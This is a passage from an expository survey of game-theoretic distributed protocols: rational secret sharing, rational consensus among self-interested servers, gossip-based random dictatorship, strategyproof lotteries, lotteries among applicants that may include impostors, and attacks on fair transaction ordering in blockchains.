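B and C do the same with the roles rotated. A participant announces a share only if the total is odd and their own coin shows 1. If all three coins show 1, everyone learns the secret. If only one does, a single share becomes public, which isn't enough for anybody to learn the secret. If two do, the total is even and nobody announces anything.

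When A is supposed to announce a share, the other two coins show either two 1s or two 0s. Silence pays only in the case of two 1s, which has probability α²/(α² + (1 − α)²). A small α makes this unlikely, but it also makes a successful attempt rare:

| α | Chance that silence pays | Cheating is not worthwhile if learning the secret alone is worth less than | Expected rounds (5/α³) |
|---|---|---|---|
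| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 40 |
| 1/4 | 1/10 | 10 | 320 |
| 1/10 | 1/82 | 82 | 5,000 |

Whoever sets α therefore needs a rough idea of how much the participants value exclusive knowledge.

Like Ben-Or's protocol, this one has no fixed limit on its running time, because participants who knew the limit would know when they could safely cheat. Message delays are not a factor here, since the network is synchronous. Halpern and Teague conjecture that no such mechanism exists for asynchronous networks. They also prove that none works for two people who each hold half of a secret, even without a time limit.

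The method extends to computing other functions of private information, but participants may then lie about their inputs. Suppose three people want to know whether the sum of their private bits is odd. If A reports the wrong bit, everyone gets the wrong answer, but A can correct it and be the only one who knows the truth. Even a trusted official who collected the bits couldn't prevent this.

### Servers that care about the decision

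In *Rational Consensus* (2020), Halpern and Vilaça consider servers whose owners care which value wins. Each owner prefers consensus on their own server's input to consensus on the other value, and prefers either to a failure to agree. The network is synchronous, and servers fail only by crashing. The decision must be some server's input, and it must be fair, meaning that if c of the n servers are correct and start with v, then v wins with probability at least c/n.

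Halpern and Vilaça first look for an *ex post* equilibrium, in which no owner could gain by deviating even if they knew all the inputs and exactly who would crash, when, and after sending which messages. They prove that no fair protocol achieves this if even one server may crash.

Let A start with 1, and B and C with 0. If nobody crashes, or if A crashes just after the decision, fairness requires the decision to be 1 with probability at least 1/3. If A crashes before sending anything, B and C can't rule out that A's input was also 0, so they must decide 0.

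If A crashes earlier and earlier, its messages disappear one at a time. At some point, the loss of a single message, say one to B, reduces the chance of deciding 1 to zero. When B receives this message, it can pretend that it didn't. The decision is then certain to be 0, which is what B's owner wants.

Like the FLP proof, this proof changes one detail at a time until the outcome changes, but here the last change reveals a lie that benefits B. B can tell it undetected because a protocol that tolerates crashes must also tolerate missing messages. The servers still agree, but on a different value. The proof also covers protocols that use coin flips, so randomness doesn't help.

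Giving up fairness may not help either. Suppose servers A, B and C decide by majority vote, with ties going to 0. A and B want 1, and C wants 0. A crashes after sending its vote only to C. If C forwards A's vote, 1 wins two to one, but if C withholds it, the vote is tied and 0 wins.

In practice, C's owner wouldn't know in advance which servers would crash. Halpern and Vilaça therefore assume a probability distribution over inputs and crashes. The distribution must treat all servers alike and make it unlikely that a crash leaves only one server with some piece of information. Under these assumptions, they construct a fair protocol that is a Nash equilibrium and tolerates t crashes whenever t + 1 is less than n.

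The protocol draws one server at random and adopts its input. In a simple version, all servers forward each other's inputs for t + 1 rounds, together with random numbers whose sum determines the winner. But suppose there are five servers, up to three may crash, and only server 1 wants a 1. Server 2 crashes in the first round after sending its input to server 1 alone. If server 1 then pretends to crash too, server 2's input is lost, but the others already have server 1's input, so server 1's chance of winning the draw rises from 1/5 to 1/4.

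The lie is risky, because if three other servers really do crash, the last one counts four crashes, concludes that somebody is cheating and refuses to decide. If crashes are rare, though, the possible gain can outweigh this risk. The full protocol makes three changes:

- The draw includes only servers that still seem to be running at the end of the first round in which nobody appears to have crashed. A server that pretends to crash therefore risks losing its own place in the draw.
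- Secret sharing hides the random numbers until the last round, so no server can predict the winner while it could still influence the draw.
- Messages contain random numbers that the recipient must repeat later as proof of what it received, so a server that lies about a message will probably be caught.

A server that detects a lie refuses to decide, which is the worst outcome for everyone, including its owner. Halpern and Vilaça show that carrying out this threat can be rational if the server believes that whoever lied has already given up on consensus.

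The assumption that all servers are equally likely to crash is reasonable for identical machines but fails if one bank is known to have worse hardware. The analysis also covers only one server deviating at a time. *Rational Uniform Consensus with General Omission Failures* (2022) assumes similar preferences and studies processes that may fail to send or receive some of their messages.

Halpern and Vilaça argue that any solution to this problem must be a random dictatorship. They treat 0, 1 and no consensus as three outcomes and apply Gibbard's 1977 theorem. But that theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking, and here everyone ranks no consensus last. With only 0 and 1 in contention, a majority vote also gives nobody a reason to misreport their input. Randomness is necessary because of the fairness condition, which requires 1 to win with probability exactly c/n, as under random dictatorship,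 if nobody crashes and c of the n servers start with 1.

### A random dictator chosen by gossip

In Halpern and Vilaça's protocol, every server sends messages to every other, which becomes expensive in large networks. Clementi, Gualà and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Fair Consensus in the GOSSIP Model*, let each participant contact only one other per round. Their protocol takes on the order of log n rounds and works like this:

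1. Each participant chooses some random numbers and, for each number, a random recipient.
2. Participants ask a few others which numbers they plan to send to whom, and record the answers.
3. Everyone sends their numbers, and each participant adds up those they receive.
4. The participant with the lowest total (after removing multiples of n³) wins. This total spreads through the network, together with the numbers behind it and the winner's preferred value.
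5. Participants compare what they have heard and check it against their records. If anything doesn't match, the protocol fails, which nobody wants. Otherwise they adopt the winner's value.

All working participants have the same chance of winning, so a value that 30 percent of them support wins with probability 30 percent. This is random dictatorship without an official to draw the ballot. To avoid Halpern and Vilaça's impossibility result, Clementi and colleagues assume that any faulty participants failed before the protocol started. An adversary may choose which participants fail, and the failed participants may make up any fixed fraction of the network below 100 percent.

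The protocol also withstands coalitions, as long as their size grows more slowly than n/log n. If a participants are working and b of them form a coalition, then with high probability they can't raise their combined chance of producing the winner above b/a. This guarantees that at least one member doesn't gain from cheating. Members with different favourites might still concentrate their combined chance on one member's favourite, but this would leave some of them worse off.

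A draw is easier to protect if participants care only about being chosen themselves. Altman and Tennenholtz (2008), in *Strategyproof Deterministic Lotteries under Broadcast Communication*, give an example with four people, in which A, B and C each publicly announce a random bit:

| Winner | Announcements |
|---|---|
| A | B and C both say 0 |
| B | A says 0 and C says 1 |
| C | A and B both say 1 |
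| D | A and C say 0 and B says 1, or A and C say 1 and B says 0 |

Each person wins in two of the eight possible cases. No one's own bit affects whether they win, so speaking last gives no advantage. Altman and Tennenholtz prove that such a draw is impossible with two or three people, but can produce any desired probabilities with four or more. They contrast this with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, where the impossibility begins at three alternatives. Voters in that theorem may rank the alternatives in any order, whereas here each person wants only to win.

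Like Ben-Or and Linial's leader election, the draw is unsafe if participants also care who else wins. For example, if A has said 0 and B has said 1, C can choose whether B or D wins.

### Choosing from doubtful claims

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer study a different combination of voting and faults. An organiser has to select ℓ of n applicants, each of whom reports their own skill. Up to t of them are impostors with no skill, and an adversary chooses who the impostors are to make the selected team as weak as possible.

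Suppose a chess club needs one player. Four applicants claim skills of 8, 7, 5 and 4, and one of them is an impostor. A deterministic rule can't guarantee any skill, because the applicant it selects may be the impostor. A fair coin toss between the top two guarantees an expected skill of at least 3.5, provided the adversary must choose the impostor before seeing the result.

The club can do better by making the probabilities inversely proportional to the claims. Each applicant in the draw then contributes the same expected skill, so it makes no difference which one is the impostor. If the draw includes the i highest claims v₁ to vᵢ, the guaranteed expected skill is

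(i − t)/(1/v₁ + … + 1/vᵢ).

| Applicants in the draw | Guaranteed expected skill |
|---|---|
| Top one | 0 |
| Top two | 3.73 |
| Top three | 4.27 |
| All four | 4.18 |

The best draw includes the top three, with probabilities of about 26.7, 30.5 and 42.7 percent. It guarantees 53 percent of the 8 that the club could have if it trusted every claim.

If the club needs two players, even a deterministic rule can guarantee a total of at least 7, by picking the applicants who claim 8 and 7. The best lottery guarantees an expected total of 8.55, which is 22 percent more. As in consensus, randomness does not help against an adversary who knows the result of the draw in advance.

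The model also takes honest applicants' claims as given, although those applicants may want to be chosen. In the draw for one place, the applicant with a skill of 8 could raise their chance from 26.7 to 29.4 percent by claiming 7. The applicant with a skill of 4 has no chance if they report it honestly, but would have a 30 percent chance if they claimed 5. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer leave such incentives to future work and suggest starting from Kfir Eliaz's 2002 paper on fault-tolerant implementation, which concerns mechanisms that must work even if some players behave arbitrarily.

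### The order of transactions

The servers that maintain a blockchain must agree on the order of its transactions as well as their content. The order can be worth a lot of money, because someone who learns of a large purchase before it goes through can buy first and sell at a higher price afterwards. If a single server chose the order, its owner could profit this way, so several protocols have a group of servers report the order in which they received the transactions, then combine the reports.

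This can produce the same majority cycle as Wood, Mendes and Pulaj's rankings, for example if three servers receive transactions x, y and z in the orders x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. According to *Travelers* (2024), earlier work addressed this with a weaker standard, batch-order fairness, under which all the transactions in a cycle are delivered together. But a cycle can span several blocks of the ledger, and its transactions may then have to wait.

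*Travelers* points out that another standard, ordering linearizability, avoids this problem. It requires x to come before y only if every correct server received x before any of them received y. These requirements can't form a cycle, because a cycle would mean that x arrived before itself.

Cycles don't arise only by accident. *Condorcet Attack Against Fair Transaction Ordering* (2023) warns that adversaries can create them deliberately. Suppose all three servers receive x before y, and an attacker sends two more transactions, p and q, to the servers at different times:

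| Server | Order received |
|---|---|
| A | x, y, p, q |
| B | q, x, y, p |
| C | p, q, x, y |

Majorities now put x before y, y before p, p before q, and q before x. This cycle puts all four transactions in the same batch, so batch-order fairness no longer guarantees that x comes before y. The attacker doesn't need to control a server, and all three servers report honestly.

Drawing one server at random and using its order would prevent this attack, since x comes before y on every list. It would also give x, y and z in the earlier cycle an equal chance of coming first. But each Byzantine server would be drawn with probability 1/n and could then put its own transactions first.

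A self-interested server would do the same. Random dictatorship gives voters a reason to reveal which result they want, which is all an election requires of them. But a ledger requires each server to report the order in which it received the transactions, and a server's owner who profits from a different order has no reason to report the true one.
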